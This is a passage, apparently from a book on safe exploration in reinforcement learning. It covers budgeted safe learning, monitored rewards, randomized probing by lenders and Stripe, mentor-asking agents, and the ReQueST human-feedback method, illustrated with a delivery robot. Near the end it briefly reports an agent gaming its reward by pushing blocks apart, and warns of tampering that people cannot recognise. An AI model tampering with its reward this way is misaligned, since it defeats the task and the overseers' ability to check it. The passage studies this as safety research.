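Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. In five simulated tasks, they trained the cautious policy under altered dynamics, then let SOOPER learn under the true ones. It kept to the budget throughout and matched or beat every other method that did so. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a cautious policy trained in a physics-based simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward without exceeding the budget.

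The race car is the more informative test because the experimenters chose the altered dynamics in the simulated tasks but did not control the gap between the simulator and the real car. But both guarantees assume that the true dynamics are among the models the agent considers, and both need known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, the same kind of limit that caused problems for SafeOpt.

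If the assumption about the models fails, the check can approve a plan that exceeds the failure limit. Suppose the delivery robot's operators allow a total of 0.5 expected failures over two deliveries, and the robot plans to use the ramp once and then return to the corridor. Its worst model predicts 0.25 failures on the ramp and 0.20 in the corridor, a total of 0.45, so the check allows the plan. In case B the true total is 0.90, which is above the limit.

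SOOPER normally adds a penalty for uncertainty, and this penalty might stop the robot. The practical version measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, so a mistake they all share would not raise the penalty.

The fallback must also remain available when the robot needs it, and a robot that has fallen off the ramp cannot return to the corridor. SOOPER's budget limits the expected total cost, so it allows a small chance of a very large cost. Wendl and colleagues leave two harder problems for future work: keeping the agent out of particular states with high probability, and learning in one continuous run. Their experiments reset the agent after each episode, which would not be possible with a wrecked robot.

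### Probing in a simulator

The robot can try the ramp in a simulator as often as the operators like, because a simulated fall breaks nothing. But a simulator tuned to the corridor log is no more reliable about the ramp than any other model fitted to that log. A thousand simulated trips would give a precise estimate of the success rate in the simulator, but the real rate could still be 30%.

A simulator adds evidence if its simulation of the ramp is based on another source, such as the wheel manufacturer's grip tests. It can also help the operators plan a real trial. By varying the simulated grip, they could find out how a fall would happen, where to put a barrier and which measurement would give the earliest warning.

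Designers can try to allow for a simulator's errors by setting a maximum gap between its predictions and reality, as Wendl and colleagues do in one version of their method. But as with the Lipschitz constant, data from places the robot has visited cannot show that this maximum is large enough for the ramp.

### When a visit reveals nothing

So far, each trip up the ramp has shown whether the delivery succeeded. In practice, the robot might leave a parcel at the top and only occasionally hear back from the recipient. Researchers call such problems monitored Markov decision processes. In these, a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, but the reward counts either way.

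*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which even an optimistic agent gets stuck. The agent stands near one end of a row of cells, with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts out believing that both coins are equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button. It never sees the reward, so its estimate doesn't change, and it takes the same coin every time. To learn which coin is better, it has to push the button even though it knows that this will lower its immediate reward.

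Pessimism can also make an agent give up too soon on observing a reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) considers environments where the agent can never see some rewards. An optimistic agent would keep trying to see them forever. The paper's agent instead assumes that any reward it has never seen is the lowest possible, which gives the best worst-case result if the reward really is unobservable. But if the monitor shows a reward only some of the time, the agent may give up before it has tried enough times to see it.

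They therefore reserve some episodes for trying to see new rewards. In these episodes, the agent favours actions whose rewards it has never seen but might still see. After n unsuccessful attempts, it treats the chance of seeing the reward on the next one as at most

$$1-e^{-\beta/n}$$

where β sets how sure the agent wants to be. With β = 3, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, this limit is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 5% after 59. The agent's interest in an action therefore fades gradually, and in the experiments the share of episodes reserved for this purpose shrank over time.

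Kazemipour and colleagues tested whether the reserved episodes were necessary. In a small grid, the agent had to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake and several cells whose reward of −10 it could never see. When the monitor always showed the other rewards, a version that was pessimistic from the start and had no reserved episodes did as well as the full method, because a single visit was enough to tell whether a reward was observable. When the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, the simpler version failed because it gave up on rewards that it would eventually have seen. The full method still found the best worst-case policy, but it took longer.

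Some of this delay is unavoidable. Kazemipour and colleagues show that the time their method needs grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. They also prove, in a simpler setting, that no method can avoid this dependence. If the robot's operators hear about one delivery in 20, they need 80 ramp trips on average to get four results. In case B, about 56 of those trips would fail, and most of the failures would go unreported.

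### Lenders and employers that probe on purpose

Many organisations are like the operators of the robot fleet. They make thousands of separate decisions, one bad result rarely ends the experiment, and what they learn from a few cases applies to many others. Probing can then do little harm to overall results. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, compares a policy that always follows its own ranking with one that acts at random in 8% of decisions. In two versions of the simulation, the random actions lowered the average score by 0.57% and 0.49%. The benchmark has not yet measured the effect on the cash collected when debts are fully settled.

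Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran an experiment with a South African lender that normally rejected half of its new applicants. The lender's managers suspected their branches were too strict. Of roughly 3,000 new applicants, loan officers approved 1,405, rejected 705 as clearly too risky and labelled 787 as marginal rejections. A computer then randomly chose 325 of the marginal applicants for the officers to approve.

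The extra loans appeared to be profitable, though much less so than the lender's ordinary ones, and the exact profit depended on assumptions about costs. Six to twelve months later, the applicants chosen for approval were more likely than the others to have kept their jobs. They also had higher incomes and reported less hunger, but more stress and depression. The lender had found an opportunity it had been missing, and had risked only about 170 loans, with a median size of $127, to find it.

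The number was so low because loan officers approved only 53% of the applicants they were instructed to approve. Their pay depended partly on how well loans performed, so they had a reason to refuse the riskier applicants. Caution can therefore shrink an experiment that managers have already agreed to. The lender also learned nothing about the 705 applicants it considered too risky to include. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a similar design near Manila, where a lender's scoring model approved marginal applicants with preset probabilities.

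Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe used probing to correct a fraud detector that blocked payments with a risk score above 50. When Stripe retrained the model a year later, the new version did much worse. Fraudsters may have adapted, but Manapat attributes most of the decline to the blocking, which had removed the riskiest payments from the training data. Stripe then let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked and counted each one 20 times in training and testing, a form of importance weighting.

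Stripe then improved on the flat 5% by letting through more payments just above the threshold and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. A payment that scores 51 is a close call, so its outcome is informative, while one that scores 100 is probably fraud and will probably cost money. Manapat compares this to a risk team setting a monthly budget for deliberate fraud losses to evaluate the company's model.

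This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it leaves the model's most confident judgements almost untested. If 1,000 payments a month score 100 and the company lets through one in 10,000 of them, it will see the outcome of such a payment about once every ten months. A group of honest customers whom the model wrongly scores at 100 could stay blocked for years. The South African lender's experiment also left the most confident rejections untested, since it covered only the marginal ones.

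An agent can instead look for cases unlike its existing data, even if its model rates them poorly. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested this on job applications to a Fortune 500 company by comparing two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for applicants whose features were rare in the training data, as in the optimistic rule described earlier. Both learned from the results of their choices after every 100 applicants.

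| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with exploration | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploration lowered the hiring rate by 5 percentage points compared with the algorithm that did not explore, but both did far better than the recruiters. The exploring algorithm also chose many more applicants from groups the company had rarely interviewed. The other algorithm chose even fewer of them than the recruiters had, so it would have learned little about them.

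These figures are estimates from past records, because neither algorithm chose real interviewees. For applicants the company never interviewed, Li, Raymond and Bergman inferred the outcome from similar applicants it did interview. This works only if recruiters had no important information that was missing from the records. That assumption is plausible, since recruiters saw little beyond the résumé. Applicants who got past strict recruiters also did no better than those who got past lenient ones, which supports the assumption.

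The records also limited what the exploring algorithm could learn. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm received five results. A live trial would have produced all 50 results, but the company would have had to pay for 45 more interviews.

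## Asking a mentor to act

The robot can also leave some of its decisions to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses an action for it on request. Suppose the building manager is the mentor. On days when the robot asks, the manager picks the route, and the robot drives it and records the result. If the robot asks with probability θ, its behaviour is a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi(a\mid h)=\theta\,\pi^{m}(a\mid h)+(1-\theta)\,\pi^{\beta}(a\mid h)$$

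Here π^m is the manager's policy, π^β is the robot's own cautious policy and h is the history so far. As long as θ is above zero, the robot's log can contain anything the manager might do. The earlier proof that the log cannot reveal the error no longer applies, because it assumed the robot never uses the ramp. If the robot asks on 5% of days and the manager picks the ramp on half of those, the robot goes up the ramp once every 40 days. At that rate, the 12 trips that would expose the hazard in case B take about 480 days.

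A robot that asked every day would save nobody any work, so the main design problem is when to ask.

### Cohen and Hutter's rule

Cohen and Hutter give their agent two sets of beliefs, one about the world and one about the policy the mentor follows. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models by their current probability and keeps the likeliest ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95%.
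2. It finds the policy whose worst expected reward among these models is highest. Call this worst-case value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their current probabilities. It then calculates X, the value that this mentor would earn in this world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z and asks the mentor to act if X > Y + Z. It also asks if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own cautious policy.

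The random number has to come arbitrarily close to zero now and then, so that even a small chance that the mentor could earn more eventually leads the agent to ask again.

Suppose the manager always takes the ramp and the robot knows this. The robot's belief about the ramp is spread evenly from 75% to 90%, and Z is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The corridor gives Y = 0.80. If the robot draws the model with a 90% ramp, X is 0.90, and it asks if Z is below the gap of 0.10, which has a 5% chance. If it draws a model that puts the ramp at 80% or less, it doesn't ask. On average it asks about once every 60 days.

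Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's chance of asking the mentor falls to zero, and the value of its own policy eventually falls short of the mentor's by no more than any given margin, however small. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0.5. In the long run, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

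### Respecting precedent

The safety result covers any event E that has never happened, such as the robot driving onto the ramp. With high probability, the agent will never cause E unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to describe E or know that it is dangerous.

The proof uses the same construction as the dogmatic prior. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards. Until E happens, the odds between them stay at their starting ratio, c_E, so the agent can't rule out that E would be a disaster. Here, that uncertainty protects it. If μ_E is among the models the agent keeps, every plan that causes E at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks a different plan or asks the mentor.

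The agent is sure to keep μ_E as long as its probability is above 1 − β, because the models it drops have a combined probability below that. The probability of μ_E is c_E times that of the true world, which can fall if the agent sees misleading data. But the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value w(μ) is at most 1/c. This gives the theorem:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is never first to cause }E)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

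Suppose the true world starts with a probability of 10% and the disaster version with a hundredth of that. For a 95% guarantee, β has to be at least 99.995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take every action for an initial period, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true world. If that raised the true world's probability to 90%, a β of 99.955% would be enough. A designer who can't describe a disaster can't calculate c_E for it either, so they can't be sure that any given β is high enough.

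The theorem also needs a very rich class of models. For every event the theorem covers, the class must contain a version of the true world in which that event ends all reward. Cohen and Hutter get this by including every world-model that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. Their agent is therefore an idealisation, since nobody can compute its beliefs unless the class is very simple.

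### When the true world is missing

All three results assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models. The delivery robot fails the first condition, because its models put the ramp between 75% and 90%.

Suppose again that the manager always takes the ramp. In case A, where the ramp succeeds 95% of the time, the robot's belief moves towards 90% as the successes add up. Once every model it keeps gives the ramp a success rate above 80%, the robot takes the ramp without asking. It still underestimates the ramp's success rate by 5 percentage points, but the error no longer makes it lose deliveries.

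In case B, the failures move the robot's belief towards 75%, the lowest success rate it considers possible. A ramp that works 75% of the time is worse than the corridor, so the robot has less and less reason to ask. After ten ramp trips with three successes, it asks about once every 440 days. It eventually stops asking almost entirely, still believing that the ramp works 75% of the time. The robot doesn't detect the error because its rule for asking never compares its predictions with its log.

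A wider set of models would fix both cases. If the robot started out considering every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, it would at first ask the mentor roughly once every 100 days, and the results could move its belief toward the true rate in either case. If the mentor uses the ramp, the robot can still learn while being extremely cautious in its own choices.

Asking the manager to act doesn't help if the manager always takes the corridor. Once the robot knows that, X equals Y in every model, and it never asks again, whatever range it started with. Suppose the corridor then closes, leaving only the ramp. With the original models, the ramp's worst value is 0.75 and the most that any mentor could earn is 0.90, so the chance that the robot asks before its first trip is at most 7.5%. In case B, it will probably drive onto a 30% ramp without asking. If its set of models included one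 in which the first ramp trip ends all reward, the ramp's worst value would be close to zero, and the robot would wait or ask.

### Asking in order to learn

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on curiosity, asks when it expects to learn something. It measures the information gained from a stretch of mentor actions by the KL divergence between its beliefs afterwards and its beliefs before:

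$$\mathrm{IG}=\sum_{\nu,\pi} w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)}{w_{\text{before}}(\nu,\pi)}$$

The sum runs over every combination of a world-model ν and a mentor policy π. Mentee calculates the expected gain from stretches of different lengths, and is more likely to ask when these gains are larger. For an action that either succeeds or fails, with every success rate equally likely at the start, the first trial has an expected gain of 0.19. After 80 successes in 100 trials, one more trial has an expected gain of 0.005.

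The two rules differ most for options that look bad. Suppose the robot estimates that the ramp succeeds between 10% and 60% of the time. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, it never asks the manager to act in the hope of seeing the ramp tried, because the corridor is better in every model. If the manager might take the ramp, Mentee would ask, because the result would narrow the range. Mentee can therefore discover hazards that matter only later, when the corridor closes or the goal changes.

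Mentee's chance of asking also falls to zero, because its starting uncertainty is finite and so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove this, and that its reward comes to match or exceed the mentor's. An agent with the wrong models can stop expecting to learn anything too. Once the robot in case B has settled on the 75% model, it expects to learn nothing from the next ramp trip.

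When Mentee isn't asking, it maximises its average expected reward and ignores the worst case, so it can go up the ramp on its own, like the ambiguity-neutral robot. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it might still destroy itself by acting on a belief that generalises badly.

They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells with hidden traps that each gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 6.7% of its decisions. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor knew about every trap, and both the true grid and the mentor's policy were among the possibilities Mentee considered.

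### Learning what is safe from what the mentor might do

Matching a mentor is a modest goal if the mentor is mediocre. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can approach the best possible reward with a mentor who is usually far from optimal. The mentor, whom Kosoy calls an advisor, has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
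- The advisor takes the best long-term action with a probability above some small number ε.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action in the current state under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it goes ahead, because any action the advisor might take avoids traps. Otherwise, it lets the advisor decide and learns from the advisor's choice.

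Kosoy proves limits on the lost reward and the number of questions. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on questions grows only about tenfold, and the limit on average lost reward shrinks to about a tenth. But ignoring logarithmic factors, having ten times as many hypotheses raises both limits about 32-fold, so a designer who adds hypotheses to avoid misspecification may have to accept many more questions.

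The safety check can fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Suppose the manager avoids the ramp in the rain, but the robot has no rain sensor, and under every hypothesis on its list the manager might take the ramp on any day. The robot would then treat the ramp as safe in all weather.

### How rarely an agent can ask

Cohen and Hutter's agent and Mentee ask less and less often, but the theorems about them don't bound how long this decline takes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how few questions an agent can ask over a given number of steps and still be safe. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances high. The agent never sees the chances and learns only which action the mentor takes when it asks.

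Their first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are environments in which the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. To prove this, they construct such an environment. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, the agent has two possible actions, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and zero at the edges. A coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next.

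Suppose the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent has to guess there. It guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes roughly 450,000 risky steps. If risk changes no faster than one unit per unit of distance, the wrong action's average risk is 1 in 40,000. On average, the agent would then cause about 11 catastrophes, and its chance of causing none is about 1 in 77,000.

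The agent cannot succeed here because the mentor's policy has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the manager might send the robot up the ramp with loads below some limit and through the corridor with heavier ones. The class of all such policies, one for each limit, has a VC dimension of 1, because no limit would send the lighter of two loads through the corridor and the heavier one up the ramp. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly, a few of the mentor's answers can be enough to predict most of the others.

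### Local generalisation

A learnable policy still leaves the agent with a few wrong predictions, and one of them could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues limit the harm of each mistake with an assumption they call local generalisation:

$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi^{m}(x))-\mu(x,\pi^{m}(x'))\,\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π^m(x) is the mentor's choice in x. The left side compares the mentor's choice in x with the mentor's choice in another situation, x′. If the two situations are similar, the action chosen in x′ is almost as safe in x as the one chosen in x.

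Suppose the manager has sent the robot up the ramp with 20 kg, and today's load is 21 kg. If L is 0.1 percentage points per kilogram, taking the ramp again is at most 0.1 percentage points less safe than the manager's choice today. But if the motor stalls above 20.5 kg, the manager would choose the corridor, and the ramp could be far more dangerous. The assumption is then false, just as SafeOpt's assumption is false when safety drops suddenly somewhere it hasn't tested.

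The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It also asks the mentor some questions at random, to keep learning. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The learning keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each one small. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the algorithm asks and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall towards zero.

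Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't need to know L, although the guarantee is weaker when L is large. It also has no models of the environment, so it can't be wrong about the ramp in the way the delivery robot is. It relies instead on the class of mentor policies and the measure of similarity, and either could be wrong.

### When mistakes are permanent

Avoiding catastrophe is easy for a robot that never moves. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also require the agent to earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. (The journal version came out in 2026.)

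Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low. An agent without help can only guess. They point out that the reward guarantees of Cohen and Hutter's agent, like asymptotic optimality, don't count past mistakes against an agent. Their own measure compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same place, so a permanent mistake counts at every later step.

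In this setting, local generalisation must also cover where actions lead. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar state, the probabilities of its next state must be close to those under the mentor's own choice. The paper proves that the agent's total lost reward is at most about the number of steps times its total extra risk of catastrophe. That risk falls towards zero as the planned run gets longer, so the average loss per step does too.

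The guarantee takes effect slowly when situations have many features. With n features and T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), as long as situations don't become more spread out over time.

| Features | Limit on the number of questions grows as | Increase in steps needed to halve the limit on the question rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 16 times |
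| 3 | T^0.875 | 256 times |
| 10 | T^0.955 | 4.2 million times |

The agent may have to ask its mentor to act in every region of the space of situations, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with existing records so that it doesn't have to ask in every region. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations. Kosoy's limits don't depend on the number of features, but only because they assume a finite number of states, and a real robot may never see exactly the same situation twice.

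Early experiments suggest that asking for help can work even without a perfect measure of uncertainty. Tu Trinh and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that behaves well in training pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings. They let agents ask for help when uncertain. Their paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), reports that this mostly worked, though the methods had substantial weaknesses. Recognising unfamiliar situations is still a weak point. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut notes that researchers have studied this problem widely for image classifiers but less for systems that act.

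### What a mentor costs

The most obvious drawback is the demand on the mentor's time. Mentee handed over 6.7% of its decisions. At that rate, a robot that made one decision a second would ask about 5,800 questions a day. None of these rules weighs the benefit of a question against the burden of answering it. The theorems also assume that the mentor acts immediately, but a manager who takes a minute to respond can't help a robot that is already sliding down the ramp.

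The mentor's actions can do damage too. Suppose again that one ramp failure in ten wrecks the robot. In case B, a manager who sends it up the ramp 12 times exposes it to the same 58% chance of destruction as a deliberate trial would. The mentor makes exploration safer only by knowing something the robot doesn't, such as which days are dry. Cohen and Hutter's theorem explicitly allows for the mentor causing an event for the first time, and after that it no longer guarantees that the agent won't repeat it.

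Plaut and colleagues likewise promise only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. A mentor with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision has a 63% chance of causing one within 10,000 decisions. They argue that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI there.

A mentor may also fail to recognise the danger in a plan that an agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter point out that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are too complicated or strange for them to try. The manager might never think of sending the robot up the ramp backwards with two trailers, but might approve the plan if the robot suggested it. This is a reason to have the mentor choose the action rather than approve the agent's choice.

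Cohen and colleagues accept that asking a mentor to approve actions is better than their own method if the mentor can reliably spot risky actions as they come up, because blocking only those actions interferes less with an agent that otherwise works well. A veto therefore suits familiar dangers better than new ones. Asking the mentor to choose the action also has limits. If the robot asks for help only when it is halfway up the ramp with two trailers, the manager has to take over in a situation they would never have entered and may not know how to leave.

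The last drawback of relying on a mentor is that actions the mentor never takes are likely to stay untested. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take. If the manager always uses the corridor, the opportunity in case A stays hidden however long the robot works. Kosoy's agent can outperform a poor advisor, but only because the advisor occasionally takes the best action. The robot also can't tell why the manager avoids the ramp. The manager may have seen robots fall there or may never have considered it, but the robot's log records only that the manager chose the corridor.

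## Asking people about situations the agent has not entered

A manager who always takes the corridor gives the robot no data about the ramp, but the operators can describe a trip up it, or show the manager a simulated video of one, and ask how good or bad the result would be. Because answering doesn't require anyone to use the ramp, the manager can also judge events that nobody would want to cause, such as the robot rolling back down into a group of visitors.

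### Choosing what to ask

The operators could simulate far more trips than the manager has time to watch, so they need a way to pick the useful ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a full method for this, called ReQueST. It assumes that a person knows which states are good and which are unsafe, while the agent knows neither. The method has five steps:

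1. The agent learns a model of the environment from off-policy data, such as recordings of random behaviour.
2. It uses the model to make up trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step of these trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The agent then returns to step 2, until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
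5. The agent plans its real actions with the environment model and the predicted rewards.

In step 2, the agent looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- Uncertain trajectories are those on which the networks disagree most.
- Trajectories with a high predicted reward can expose bad behaviour that the networks wrongly rate as good.
- Trajectories with a low predicted reward add examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data.
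- Novel trajectories differ from everything the person has labelled so far.

The other three kinds of trajectory can reveal a mistake that all the networks share, which disagreement between the networks can't. For example, if the networks all rate a harmless place as unsafe, a low-reward trajectory may lead there, and the person can correct the rating.

The agent also has to decide how realistic a trajectory should be. If J(τ) is the score of trajectory τ on one of the four criteria and p(τ) is its probability under the environment model, the agent picks the trajectory that maximises

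$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

With a large λ, it shows only scenes that are likely under its model. With λ = 0, it can show anything, including scenes that make no sense to the person.

### A trap the agent had never seen

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a square map with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent always started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the final test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two other methods could collect human feedback only on places the agent had reached during training, so they collected almost none on the trap. They detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST detected all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

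The high-reward trajectories were also useful. Early in training, the networks rated moving up and to the right as good even beyond the goal. The agent therefore made up trajectories that ended in the upper right corner, and the labels on these trajectories corrected the mistake.

This test was easy in some ways. The users were simulated, so a program gave the correct label every time. Reddy and colleagues also programmed the rules of movement into the environment model instead of having the agent learn them, and they set λ to zero. A question could then include a jump from the starting corner to any point on the map, although the real agent could move at most a hundredth of the map's width in one step. When the agent started from the same corner in the test as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

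In a car racing game, the agent learned its environment model from random driving. Random behaviour can lead to unsafe states, so part of the risk moves to the data collection stage. A delivery robot that gathered its data this way would go up the ramp, which the operators wanted to avoid, about as often as down the corridor. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model can serve many later tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each one, and that recordings of safe expert behaviour could replace the random data.

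### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) followed that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring a simulated 3D arena, with instructions to avoid anything unsafe. The agent learned its environment model from recordings of this exploration. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching clips the model had generated and rating every moment of each one from −1 to 1 by drawing a curve.

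The task was to collect three apples without falling off the edge of the arena. A standard reinforcement learning agent learned to collect all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST collected two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training. All of these falls were mistakes by the contractors while they explored.

Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the training without any recordings of falls. The environment model then had no example of what happens beyond the edge, but the agent was about as safe as before. This is probably because raters were instructed to give negative ratings close to the edge, so the agent could learn to keep away from it without any example of a fall. Similarly, the manager could rate the foot of the ramp as dangerous even if the robot's models had no examples of accidents there.

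This method depends on people being able to see the danger coming. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the gripper opens. They also note that for some tasks, such as flying a helicopter, few people could supply the safe recordings.

In a second version of the arena, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The standard agent kept its reward high by pushing the blocks apart, and it collected almost no apples. The ReQueST agent was the only one that did the task, because the contractor had rated going near the blocks as bad. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise, and then people's labels would not help.

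### Errors about values and errors about dynamics

The value of an untried action depends on what the action would cause and on how good or bad each result would be. Let P(x) be the true probability of result x and r(x) its true reward, and let hats mark the robot's estimates. The error in the robot's estimate of the action's value then has two parts:

$$\sum_x \hat P(x)\,\hat r(x)-\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)=\sum_x \hat P(x)\big[\hat r(x)-r(x)\big]+\sum_x\big[\hat P(x)-P(x)\big]\,r(x)$$

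The first part is an error about values, and the second is an error about dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions. People can usually correct an error about values because they can look at a result and say how bad it is, but they often can't correct an error about dynamics because they don't know what an untried action would cause.

Suppose one ramp failure in ten sends the robot rolling back into people at the bottom. The robot gives this a reward of 0, like any other failure, but the manager would give it −20. Under the model in which 75% of ramp trips succeed, the robot rolls back on 2.5% of trips, so the manager's answer lowers the ramp's predicted value from 0.75 to 0.25. In case B, where only 30% of trips succeed, the robot would roll back on 7% of trips, and the ramp's true value is −1.10.

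| | Ramp's value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate before asking | 0.75 | 1.85 |
| Robot's estimate after asking | 0.25 | 1.35 |
| True value in case B | −1.10 | |

The manager answered correctly, but most of the error remains because it comes from the wrong success rate. The answer is still useful. When the corridor closed in the earlier example, the robot chose the ramp over the porter, who succeeds 70% of the time. With the manager's answer, it would have chosen the porter.

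Answers about values can also reveal an opportunity. Suppose the robot counts late deliveries as failures, and they make up four-fifths of the failures it predicts on the ramp. If the manager says nobody minds a late parcel, the ramp's worst predicted value rises from 0.75 to 0.95, and the robot then prefers the ramp to the corridor.

The dynamics model also limits which questions the robot asks. If none of its models includes rolling back, a realistic simulation never shows it, so the manager cannot object to it. With λ = 0, the robot might show it anyway. The manager would then say that rolling back is terrible, but the robot would still consider it impossible.

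Some people know about dynamics. Suppose a manager with experience of ramps would have an 80% chance of warning against this one in case B, but only a 10% chance if the ramp succeeded 75% of the time. A warning would multiply the odds of case B against the 75% model by 8, about as much as two failed trips would (2.8 × 2.8), without putting anyone at risk. But a second warning from the same manager would add almost nothing, while each extra trip provides new evidence. The operators also have to estimate the 80% and the 10%, and the manager's accuracy about the corridor is a poor guide to either.

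Even judgements about values are harder to make when the consequences take a long time to appear. Reddy and colleagues mention managing a public transit system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments as tasks where users may be unable to tell whether the agent is doing well.

### Expert guesses in policy evaluation

Medical researchers can't give patients a treatment only to see what happens, so they often have to ask about its effects instead. For example, they can ask a doctor what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) calls such an estimate a counterfactual annotation and examines how to combine annotations with real records.

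Adding the annotations to the records as extra cases can distort the estimated value of a policy. Tang and Wiens describe two equally common situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, whatever the action. Every policy therefore has a value of 0.5. If an expert annotates an untried action in the first situation only, and the analyst adds this as a new case, the first situation seems twice as common as the second. The estimated value of a new policy is then 2/3, even though the expert's annotation was correct. Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting the weight of each real case between its recorded outcome and its annotations, so that each situation counts as often as it occurred.

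This does not correct the expert's own errors. For a single situation, the bias in the estimated value of a new policy is

$$\text{bias}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\delta(a)\,\varepsilon(a)$$

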